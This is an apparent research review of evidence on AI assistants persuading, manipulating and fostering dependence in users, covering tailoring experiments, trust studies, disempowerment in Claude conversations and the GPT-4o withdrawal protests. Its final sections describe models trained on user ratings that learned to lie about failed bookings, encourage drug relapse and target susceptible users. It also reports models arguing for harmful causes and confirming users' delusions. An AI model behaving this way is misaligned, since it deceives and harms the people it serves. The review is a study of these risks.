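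Personality is also hard to read. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 3 million job interviews. Its estimates of people's traits had an average correlation of 0.37 with their actual traits, which means they explained about 14% of the differences between people. Longer conversations may reveal more. In another project, researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built AI versions of them, which reproduced their answers with a reported accuracy of 85%. An assistant that someone has used for years has far more than two hours of conversation to draw on, though much of it may be about routine tasks that reveal little about the person.

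Text can also reveal vulnerabilities. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites work in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from what people wrote. A manipulative assistant might find this more useful than a person's age, but it would still have to know what to say to change a depressed person's vote.

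### How much tailoring could add

In an invented example, an assistant tries to turn its users against the inspection law with two arguments. Argument A is about costs to small businesses, and argument B is about inspectors reading stored conversations. Half of the users are like the baker, and A moves them 8 points against the law while B moves them 2. The other half are like the student who worries about surveillance, and for them the two effects are reversed.

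If the assistant gives everyone the same argument, the average shift is 5 points, whichever argument it chooses. If it gives each person the argument that works better on them, the average shift is 8 points, so perfect knowledge of its users adds 3 points.

Real profiles contain mistakes. If the assistant's profile is right 60% of the time, the average shift is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 points, only a fifth of the possible gain. If the profile is right 40% of the time, the average falls to 4.4, and the assistant would do better to ignore it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar penalty in charity appeals, where messages tailored to the wrong person raised less than generic ones. Messages tailored to the right person raised more than generic ones in only one of the two studies.

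Let m(u, a) be how far argument a moves user u. Tailoring can add at most the average of each user's highest m(u, a), minus the highest average that any single argument achieves. If every user responds best to the same argument, the two averages are equal, and even a perfect profile of each user adds nothing. This is true even if some users move much further than others.

An assistant could also get the gain without a profile by giving everyone both arguments. If the weaker argument doesn't change the effect of the stronger one, everyone moves 8 points. In the experiments with debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so it may often have included the argument it would have chosen with a good profile.

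### Experiments with tailored arguments

The best evidence on the size of the gain comes from the *Levers* experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the AI in three ways. In the simplest, they gave it the person's initial rating of the issue and written explanation of that rating. In the second, they trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with those details and nine others, including age, education, party and trust in AI. In the third, a separate model used the same kinds of information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

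On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. The average persuasive conversation moved people by about 9 points, so tailoring accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Telling the AI to supply facts added 2.3 points. The AI probably didn't lack relevant information, since it had each person's own reasons for their view. Either people differed little in which arguments moved them, or the AI was bad at working out which argument suited whom, and the average gain doesn't show which.

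In an earlier experiment with written messages, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor political messages to people's personal attributes. The messages were persuasive, but no more so than untailored ones, even when GPT-4 had more attributes to work with. One explanation they give is that the strongest argument for a policy may depend on the policy and not on the audience, which matches the case in which everyone responds best to the same argument. Another is that GPT-4 had a false picture of what particular groups believe.

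Two psychologists, Teeny and Matz, objected that demographic facts are a poor basis for tailoring. A person who cares little about their age won't find an argument built around it more convincing. They thought personality or moral values would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their own result didn't settle the matter and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

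Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran four studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT had matched to a person's psychological profile had more influence than messages it hadn't. Some of this influence was measured by people's ratings of how persuasive or effective a message was, but someone can rate a message highly without changing their mind. Other measures, such as how much people were willing to pay or donate, are closer to what an assistant would need to affect.

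*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has the same limitation. In its first study, 1,244 people rated ten real Facebook advertisements. They found an advertisement more persuasive if its appeal to openness to new experiences matched their own level of openness. Telling people about such matching may not protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added warning pop-ups to political advertisements tailored to personality, and the advertisements still had a persuasive advantage.

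The result that most suggested a large effect has since weakened. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the other side were 81% higher against an informed GPT-4 than against an uninformed human. Humans given the same information were no more persuasive than those without it.

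That 81% reflects both the change from a human to an AI and the addition of a profile. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. The paper originally reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. Their estimate is still large, with 49% higher odds for GPT-4 with the profile, but the plausible range runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. Only 150 people debated each version of the AI, which is too few to distinguish a large gain from no gain.

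### When the AI gives advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations closer to ordinary use than a debate. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for practical advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. In some conversations, the AI had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to spend more or to depend on it emotionally. In some, it also had a profile of the user's demographics, values and personality.

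When the AI's hidden aim was harmful, people's beliefs moved 9.7 points in the intended direction if the AI had no profile of them and 10.4 points if it had one. This difference could easily be chance, but the groups were small enough that a true gain of up to about 5 points would also fit the data. The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful gain from profiles, whereas the *Levers* experiments come closer to doing so for political arguments. It does show that an AI can shift beliefs on everyday matters without knowing anything about the user beforehand.

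Shen and colleagues also tested whether profiles help a model predict who will change their mind. They gave four models the transcript of each conversation and the person's initial belief, and asked how far the belief would move. GPT-4o predicted best, with a correlation of 0.46 between its predictions and the actual changes. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores left GPT-4o's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.45, and noticeably improved the predictions of only one model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

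Tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether to approve a budget for an invented city that faced flooding. Experts had recommended the budget to cover the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It gave everyone the same counterarguments, but for some people it explained them with comparisons from their work, studies or hobbies. Some versions were also warm, with praise and emojis.

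The version of the assistant that was neither tailored nor warm was the most persuasive. Tailoring alone reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. A version that was both tailored and warm did about as well as the plain one. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that the extra comparisons may have diluted the arguments. Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed decisions. With every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

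This tests a narrow kind of tailoring, because the assistant never chose different arguments for different people. It is as if everyone got argument A and the baker also got a comparison with ovens. The result casts doubt on the idea that an assistant becomes more persuasive just by showing that it knows its user's job, but it doesn't suggest that choosing the right argument for each person would fail.

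### Five days with an AI that remembers

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people get relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model kept nothing between sessions, another's had summaries of the person's earlier sessions, and a third's had a profile drawn from a long survey about the person's life, interests and personality.

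People in the memory and survey groups noticed that the model knew more about them, but this changed little else. They felt no closer to it than the control group did, and were no more comfortable asking chatbots for advice. They didn't report revealing more about themselves or feeling more regret about what they had shared. At the end, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and neither group accepted more of the impossible ones than the control group did. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

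After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the AI's advice than the control group, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them too soon. This doesn't fit the memory group very well, because its model had no memories to use on the first day. The instructions to personalise answers, which both groups' models had and the control group's lacked, may have made the advice less appealing. The survey group's willingness to follow advice then rose faster than the control group's, so the gap between them narrowed.

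But the memory group accepted more of the AI's *plausible* suggestions for the household object, by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers hadn't planned this test in advance and didn't adjust it for the number of comparisons they made, so the result could easily be due to chance. If it held up, it would matter more than the result on impossible suggestions, because a manipulative assistant would have no reason to suggest the impossible.

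The number of personal details in users' messages also grew faster in the memory group, although people in that group didn't report being more open. This finding was exploratory too. It raises the possibility that an assistant with memory leads users to reveal more about themselves, which would allow it to build a better profile of them.

The models in this study had instructions to use only what people had stated and not to speculate, and nobody had told them to change anyone's mind. The study therefore suggests that ordinary personalisation doesn't make people defer to an AI within a week, but it doesn't test an assistant that uses what it knows about people to try to influence them.

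Memory can also change what the assistant says. Jain and Park compared five models' answers with and without the two weeks of conversation they had collected, about 90 queries per person. The added context made four of the five models more agreeable when giving personal advice. A condensed user profile had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when given artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so the amount of text may explain part of the effect. The added context made the models mirror a user's political views more, but only if they could infer those views.

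The study measured the models' answers, not whether users changed their minds. Still, it suggests that stored profiles tend to pull answers towards what each person already thinks, which makes it harder to steer a whole population in one direction. The same tendency could also help hide a slant, since users who already leaned that way would see only an assistant that agreed with them.

### Why the results differ

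Researchers sometimes credit personalisation with effects the AI would have had without it. Yazan and colleagues cite the election experiments by Lin and colleagues as an example. When Lin's team looked back at the data from three experiments, personalisation seemed to be the chatbots' most effective strategy. The team then ran a fourth in which some people got unpersonalised answers, and found no significant difference between the groups.

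The number of arguments an AI can make may also matter, because a profile should be most useful to a persuader who can make only one point. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages of a debate, so it had to choose its points carefully. In the *Levers* experiments, the AI had up to ten turns. But Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring even in single messages of about 200 words, so the number of arguments can't be the whole explanation.

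A conversation also gives the AI some of the information that a profile would contain. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI model, both did better with people than with a strictly rational bot whose knowledge and wishes they had to discover. One likely reason is that people volunteered information about themselves. People also make mistakes in reasoning and change what they care about, which could have helped the persuaders.

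An experiment that compares conversations with and without a profile may therefore measure only what the profile adds to what the AI learns in a few minutes of conversation. The nurse who asks one question about the inspection law and reads one answer tells the assistant almost nothing about who they are, so a stored profile could make more difference to that answer. The experiment with single messages is the closest test of this, and its null result is some evidence against a large effect. But in that experiment GPT-4 had only a list of personal attributes, not a record of what the person had said over months.

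The *Levers* estimate of less than a point deserves the most weight for political arguments in a single conversation, because it comes from by far the largest experiments and they compared the same AI with and without personal information. An assistant could therefore do most of its persuading by giving everyone the same arguments, and deleting its memories would offer little protection.

### Choosing whom to influence

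A profile could also help an assistant decide whom to influence, which none of these experiments measured. Suppose a million users are evenly split on the inspection law, and a reminder raises turnout by 2 percentage points among those who get it. If the assistant reminds everyone, each side gains 10,000 votes. If it reminds only the people it thinks oppose the law, and it classifies three-quarters of users correctly, the No side gains 7,500 votes and the Yes side gains 2,500. That shifts the margin by 5,000 votes toward No without changing anyone's mind.

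These numbers are invented, but the task is easier than choosing arguments because the assistant needs to know only which side someone is on. Many people will make that clear as soon as they discuss the law, and assistants are good at recognising a political position that a user has stated. For people who never mention politics, the assistant would have to guess from the rest of their history and, judging by the score of 0.52 for voting preference, would often be wrong.

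### Learning from one person's reactions

Hölbling and colleagues note that most experiments on persuasion by language models use generic messages and one-off scenarios. None of the experiments described here gave an AI years of a person's conversations and asked it to influence that person. Akbulut and colleagues say that emails, browsing histories and calendars might have different effects from the short summaries they used.

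Years of history could matter because they might show how someone has responded to arguments. This is closer to what a spouse or an old friend knows than to a record of the person's age or personality. An assistant could notice, for example, that the nurse tends to dismiss statistics but is often persuaded by hearing about a particular patient.

Engineers have begun to build such systems. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI for selling insurance that keeps a record for each customer persona. It summarises every conversation, estimates how close the persona came to committing, and notes which price concessions worked. Before replying, it adds the eight most relevant lessons from earlier conversations to the prompt, so it can reuse what worked without changing the model. Because the personas are only descriptions of customers, success with them doesn't show that the method works on real people.

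The nearest test with real people is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each hold four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the AI received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size after every turn. Participants didn't know this during the first two conversations. Opinions moved towards the AI's side in 53% of the conversations with measurements and 26% of those without.

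That is a large difference, but the experiment was tiny. Wei and colleagues also gave the AI different instructions in the conversations with measurements, telling it to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Its replies in those conversations contained fewer questions, so it may have been more persuasive because it sounded more certain, not because it interpreted heart rates correctly. Most assistants don't receive such measurements and have to judge a reaction from what the person types next.

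Learning from one person's opinions could also be slow. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, belief changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points across participants. Suppose one person's reactions vary as much from one conversation to the next, and argument A really works 6 points better on that person than argument B. An assistant would need to observe about 215 reactions to distinguish that difference from chance by the usual standard of two standard errors. At the rate at which Claude's users bring up politics, someone who starts five conversations a day would take more than twenty years to provide that many.

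One person's reactions may vary less than this, and an assistant could also learn about them from conversations on other subjects. If it saw that someone usually follows advice that comes with a story, whether about a diet or a job offer, it wouldn't need hundreds of political conversations. A developer could also train a model on many users' conversations to learn which arguments work on which kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues did something like this by training a model to choose replies using personal information, and the gain was still under a point. But they trained it on many people's reactions in single conversations, so it couldn't learn how any one person reacts over time.

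## What months of use do to trust and dependence

An assistant could become more persuasive over time even if it never learns how to persuade a particular person, because someone who has used it every day for a year may have stopped checking what it tells them. Barnes's argument about companions and trusted assistants depends on this, and most persuasion experiments can't test it because they consist of a single conversation.

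People can like an assistant, trust its answers or depend on it, and these don't always go together. None of the studies below followed people for months while an AI tried to change their political views, so the evidence on long use is indirect.

### Trust that starts high

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how an assistant's record affects whether people believe it. Students answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students were told the right answer after each discussion.

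The table gives the share of students who ended up with the AI's answer in the fifth discussion.

| Fifth question | Feedback on the answers | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure of, and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure of, and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

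Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). With feedback, students noticed that the bad assistant was often wrong, but they were about as likely to attribute this to honest mistakes as to instructions to mislead them.

This result supports the worry that an AI could earn trust by being honest and then use it to deceive. The students had been about 95% sure of a correct answer, but 67% of them gave it up after seeing that the AI had been right four times in a row. Only 38% gave up their answer among students who heard equally good advice but were never shown that it was right.

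People get this kind of confirmation when a spreadsheet formula works, but rarely on political questions. The experiment doesn't show that trust carries over from spreadsheets to politics, because all five of its questions came from the same set of puzzles.

Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in the AI started high and mostly fell when they saw mistakes. The researchers had expected people to distrust the AI at first and come to trust it as it proved reliable. In their last experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer, compared with 50% for the human advisers. After the AI had given four right answers, its success rate was 90%, which wasn't a reliable increase. A fairer comparison, which adjusted for how often the AI was arguing for the truth, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but the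 researchers hadn't planned it in advance. A record of right answers made the human advisers almost no more persuasive.

On questions like these, people show an AI little of the resistance they would show a stranger, so a long relationship may not have much resistance left to remove. People hold some political opinions more firmly than their answers to puzzles, and an AI's good track record could matter more for those opinions.

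Flattery may help too, though the evidence is only a correlation. When the AI flattered the person in its first message, it was more likely to win the argument, even after the researchers accounted for how the person had opened the conversation.

The conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average, and each person had all five in one session. Months of ordinary use would expose more mistakes. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their conversations with language models over two weeks and later reconsidered the ratings. When they changed a rating of trust, they usually lowered it, sometimes after trying a recipe or some code or checking another source. The sample is too small to settle much, but familiarity may make users more cautious as long as they can see errors. If assistants make fewer visible mistakes, users will have less reason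 to be careful about answers they can't check.

### Wanting more and enjoying it less

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the beginning became more dependent on it. This doesn't show that trust causes dependence, since lonely people, for example, might be inclined to both.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the AI's behaviour instead. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which each participant talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions cold and formal and others act as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking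 versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and revealed more about themselves as the weeks passed. Some participants talked about personal matters and others about British policy debates.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the formal ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had warmed to the formal versions. People felt less understood over the weeks, whichever version they used. Yet their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, people who had talked to those versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the relationship-seeking versions had no reliable effect on this inclination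 a month later.

The UK AI Security Institute helped run the trial. Its researcher Gausen (2025) wrote in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that people in the trial "sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". "Sought" is a little strong, because participants talked to the AI on a fixed schedule, so the trial measured what they said they wanted, not how much they would have used it. The increase in sadness also came mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

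Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by whether they came to like the AI more or less, and to want it more or less. The largest group, 45%, came to both like and want it more. Another 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency.

That 23% is weak evidence by itself, because about a quarter of people would land in this group if each person's two trends were coin tosses. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one. When relationship-seeking AI and personal conversations were compared with formal AI and political conversations, the figure was one more for every 11.

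Moderately relationship-seeking versions of Llama produced the strongest attachment, while the most relationship-seeking one put people off. Commercial models may be approaching the moderate level. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the version with the strongest effects.

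Personal conversations also increased reliance. The researchers measured this by asking people whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they acted on its advice. In the first week, people who talked about personal matters scored about 7 points higher than those who discussed policy, and in the fourth week they scored 10 points higher. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats had little effect on attachment, much as in the five-day study *Tailored to you*. The relationship-seeking versions made people feel the AI was adapting to them even when it had no memory of them.

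Four weeks of using a relationship-seeking AI did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a smaller trial with a similar result. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.

Attachment of this kind could affect many users of ordinary assistants. A third of participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general systems such as ChatGPT, though only 4% did so daily.

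### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use rather than in trials, which use volunteers and a fixed routine. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for what they call disempowerment, which means that someone's beliefs become inaccurate, or that their value judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values. They rated each conversation for its potential to do this in three ways:

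- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the person with false beliefs.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the person hands moral judgments over to the AI.
- **Action distortion:** the person hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values.

The nurse could encounter all of these. The assistant might wrongly say that the inspection law bans software for reading scans. The nurse might ask it whether privacy matters more than shorter waiting times and accept the answer. Or the nurse might send a politician a letter that the assistant wrote, without reading it first.

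Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three kinds, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. The other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of abuse or suicidal thoughts. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

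In some of these conversations, people had the AI write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Others asked it whether to shower or eat first.

An interaction can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls a patient's medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness, and so could easily override the patient's wishes, but most patients are better off for seeing one. Similarly, someone who asks an AI whether to leave a partner and gets a firm yes may make a decision that fits their values or one that doesn't, and readers usually can't tell which from the transcript.

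The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, someone appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, people had taken actions that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message the AI had written, and regretted it, typically with remarks like "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, because people may not notice such harm or may not come back to tell the AI about it.

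If people had 100 million conversations a day with an assistant and the rates for Claude applied, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion, 48,000 would involve someone who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and more than 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. One person could account for many of these conversations, and other assistants may have quite different rates.

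Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The cause of the rise is uncertain. Anthropic had released new models shortly before it, and users were talking more about personal subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer plain errors, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about them, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those still rated. The rise also doesn't show what months of use do to anyone, because the researchers didn't follow individual users.

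Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. They also rated conversations highly when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, which suggests that they hadn't noticed it was false. Their ratings were below average when they had acted against their values, which they often regretted.

This supports the earlier argument that training on users' ratings could encourage dependence. But companies don't usually train directly on raw ratings, and Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, then selected the answer to each prompt that the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so this part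 of Anthropic's training neither rewarded nor discouraged such answers.

### Delusions

In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed that the user was under surveillance or a prophet, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". The user then made a larger claim, and Claude agreed with that too. These exchanges resemble reports of "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis.

These conversations don't show that a chatbot made anyone ill. Language models, not clinicians, classified them, and nobody had the users' medical histories. A person who is already becoming delusional may turn to a chatbot because friends have started to disagree with them. The severe category also includes answers with made-up information, so 0.076% is not a rate of delusion. Constant agreement could still plausibly make some people's delusions worse, and doctors would need to follow patients to find out how often.

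These cases are poor evidence for mass steering because the AI mostly built on what each person already believed, so it led different people in different directions. We also can't infer much from these cases about how a healthy user such as the nurse would respond to a slanted answer.

### The protest over GPT-4o

Users' attachment to an assistant can also affect the company that runs it. Many people were still fond of GPT-4o's usual manner after OpenAI withdrew the update that had made it too flattering, and they protested when GPT-5 replaced the model in August 2025. VentureBeat reports that users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o and praised the model's tone and emotional responsiveness. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and restored the model for paying subscribers.

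OpenAI tried again in January 2026, announcing that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and newer models had addressed most of the complaints. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, according to Small (2026), and one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Others tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

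This time, OpenAI went ahead. It was also under pressure to do so, because several wrongful death lawsuits mentioned the model, according to Small.

The protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, although the model had done nothing to organise them. The petition's signers were a tiny minority of ChatGPT's users. The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's appeal, because only paying users could choose it. But users wanted it back for various reasons. TechRadar quotes OpenAI as saying that some needed more time to move their creative work to another model, which is an ordinary complaint about losing a useful tool.

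The episode is still relevant to the fear of a misaligned assistant, because a developer that discovered a hidden slant in a popular model would need to withdraw it quickly, and some users might fight to keep it.

### Dependence, liking and political belief

Questionnaires can make dependence look more common than it is. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of depending on AI didn't match some of the scales researchers use, particularly on time spent and dependence. One item on these scales is about wanting to use chatbots at work, which sounds more like enthusiasm than dependence.

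The clearest evidence of dependence comes from the people who asked Claude about every small decision and worried about reaching their message limit, and from some who mourned GPT-4o. The growing sadness in the trial by Kirk and colleagues is a weaker sign, because it doesn't show that people struggled after the study ended. High ratings for engaging or flattering answers and many of the requests to keep GPT-4o show only that people liked the answers or the model.

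Even devoted users of AI companions often stop using them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 no longer used chatbots at all. The study also found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But the study was observational, and its results may not describe the nearly two-thirds of the original group who didn't answer the second survey.

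Much less of this evidence concerns political belief. Jones and colleagues show that people will give up correct answers in favor of those from an AI they have reason to trust, but their study used puzzles. Some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues discussed policy with an AI for a month, but the main results don't cover whether their views on those policies changed.

Affection for an assistant may not make it more persuasive. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded by it, but a warm manner didn't increase persuasion by increasing trust.

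The closest test of repeated persuasion is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026). In it, 770 Italian adults each debated climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with an AI model once a week for four weeks, keeping the same subject and model throughout. After each session, they reported how far it had changed their opinion. The paper presents the data for other researchers to use and doesn't report whether the effect grew from week to week.

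In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had spent a month with a relationship-seeking AI were more inclined, by about 5 points out of 100, to believe that AI systems really are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain. A single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still didn't believe it, and nobody tested whether the change affected their views on regulation. But someone who thinks an AI can suffer may be less willing to let inspectors alter it or switch it off. An assistant's friendly manner could therefore shift many users' views the same way on a law allowing this, even if the assistant never mentioned the law.

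## Whether models acquire an aim to manipulate

In most of the persuasion experiments, the AI tried to change people's minds because researchers had told it to. The results therefore show what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. An actor who plays a swindler convincingly could probably swindle people, but most never try. An assistant would need both the ability and the inclination before it set out to turn its users against the inspection law.

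An aim also differs from a bias. A system has an aim, in the sense used here, if its behaviour keeps pushing towards one outcome and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it really wants anything. Suppose an assistant disparages the inspection law because it learned from text full of complaints about regulation. That is a bias, and the assistant would probably disparage restaurant hygiene inspections too, whoever was listening. An assistant that aimed to avoid inspection would have no reason to criticise restaurant inspections. It would try another argument if the first one failed, and it might answer fairly whenever it suspected a test.

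Nobody has found a model in public use pursuing a political aim of its own. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models lean politically, but those leanings look like biases rather than aims, and the one they traced in Grok came from an instruction its developer wrote. An aim could still arise if training rewards a model for winning approval, if someone plants a loyalty in it, or if very capable systems tend to seek power.

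### Persuading on request

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things when asked. The researchers gave each model 600 claims to argue for in conversation with a simulated user, and a separate model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The claims ranged from the merits of cake over pie to conspiracy theories and calls for kidnapping. One category concerned human control of AI and included the claim that the user should give the model full access to a computer system.

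Every model argued for the harmless claims, and many argued for harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an emotional case for joining ISIS, and GPT-4o mini tried to convince a user to attack strangers with a wrench. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade users on the most objectionable topics in about 30% of cases. GPT-4o refused on 10% to 40% of the clearly harmful topics, but almost never refused after the researchers retrained it on harmful examples. After the researchers told Google about the results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 argued for the extreme claims less often, by over 50 percentage points. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

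The aim in these conversations came from the person who wrote the request. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Gemini would bring up ISIS unprompted. The test also wouldn't reveal a hidden aim, because a model that was working against the inspection law could still get a perfect score by refusing to argue for kidnapping. The results are more informative about misuse. Whoever writes a model's instructions can supply the aim, and many models will go along with it.

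### Learning to manipulate for approval

A model could acquire an unintended habit of manipulation if its training rewards it for pleasing people. The update that made GPT-4o too flattering was a mild case. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more manipulative such training could make a model.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. It talked to simulated users in four kinds of conversation, and other language models rated its replies as those users might. The researchers then trained Llama to write more like its best-rated replies and less like its worst-rated ones, and repeated the cycle with the new version.

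| Conversation | What users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Approval of something harmful they wanted to do, such as returning to drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket or table | Hearing nothing about a failure in the booking system | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | Conversations after they had made the harmful choice and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers so that they would go ahead |
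| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's view, however extreme |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The political conversations barely support the fear of mass steering, because a model that agrees with everyone pushes people in opposite directions.

The advice on risky choices is more worrying because the model had, in effect, learned to change what people did so that they would be easier to please. These users were undecided, like the transplant patient who wondered whether to skip a day's medication. The model played down the risk, the patient skipped the dose and felt wonderful, and the next replies got better ratings. A real assistant might similarly learn to push users towards the opinions of people who rate it more highly, but nobody has shown this happening.

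### Singling out the susceptible

Because most people would not reward an assistant for encouraging a drug habit, Williams and colleagues ran a version of the emotional support conversations in which only some users rewarded harmful replies. The model could see a memory of each user with clues to their character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful replies, while behaving well with almost everyone else.

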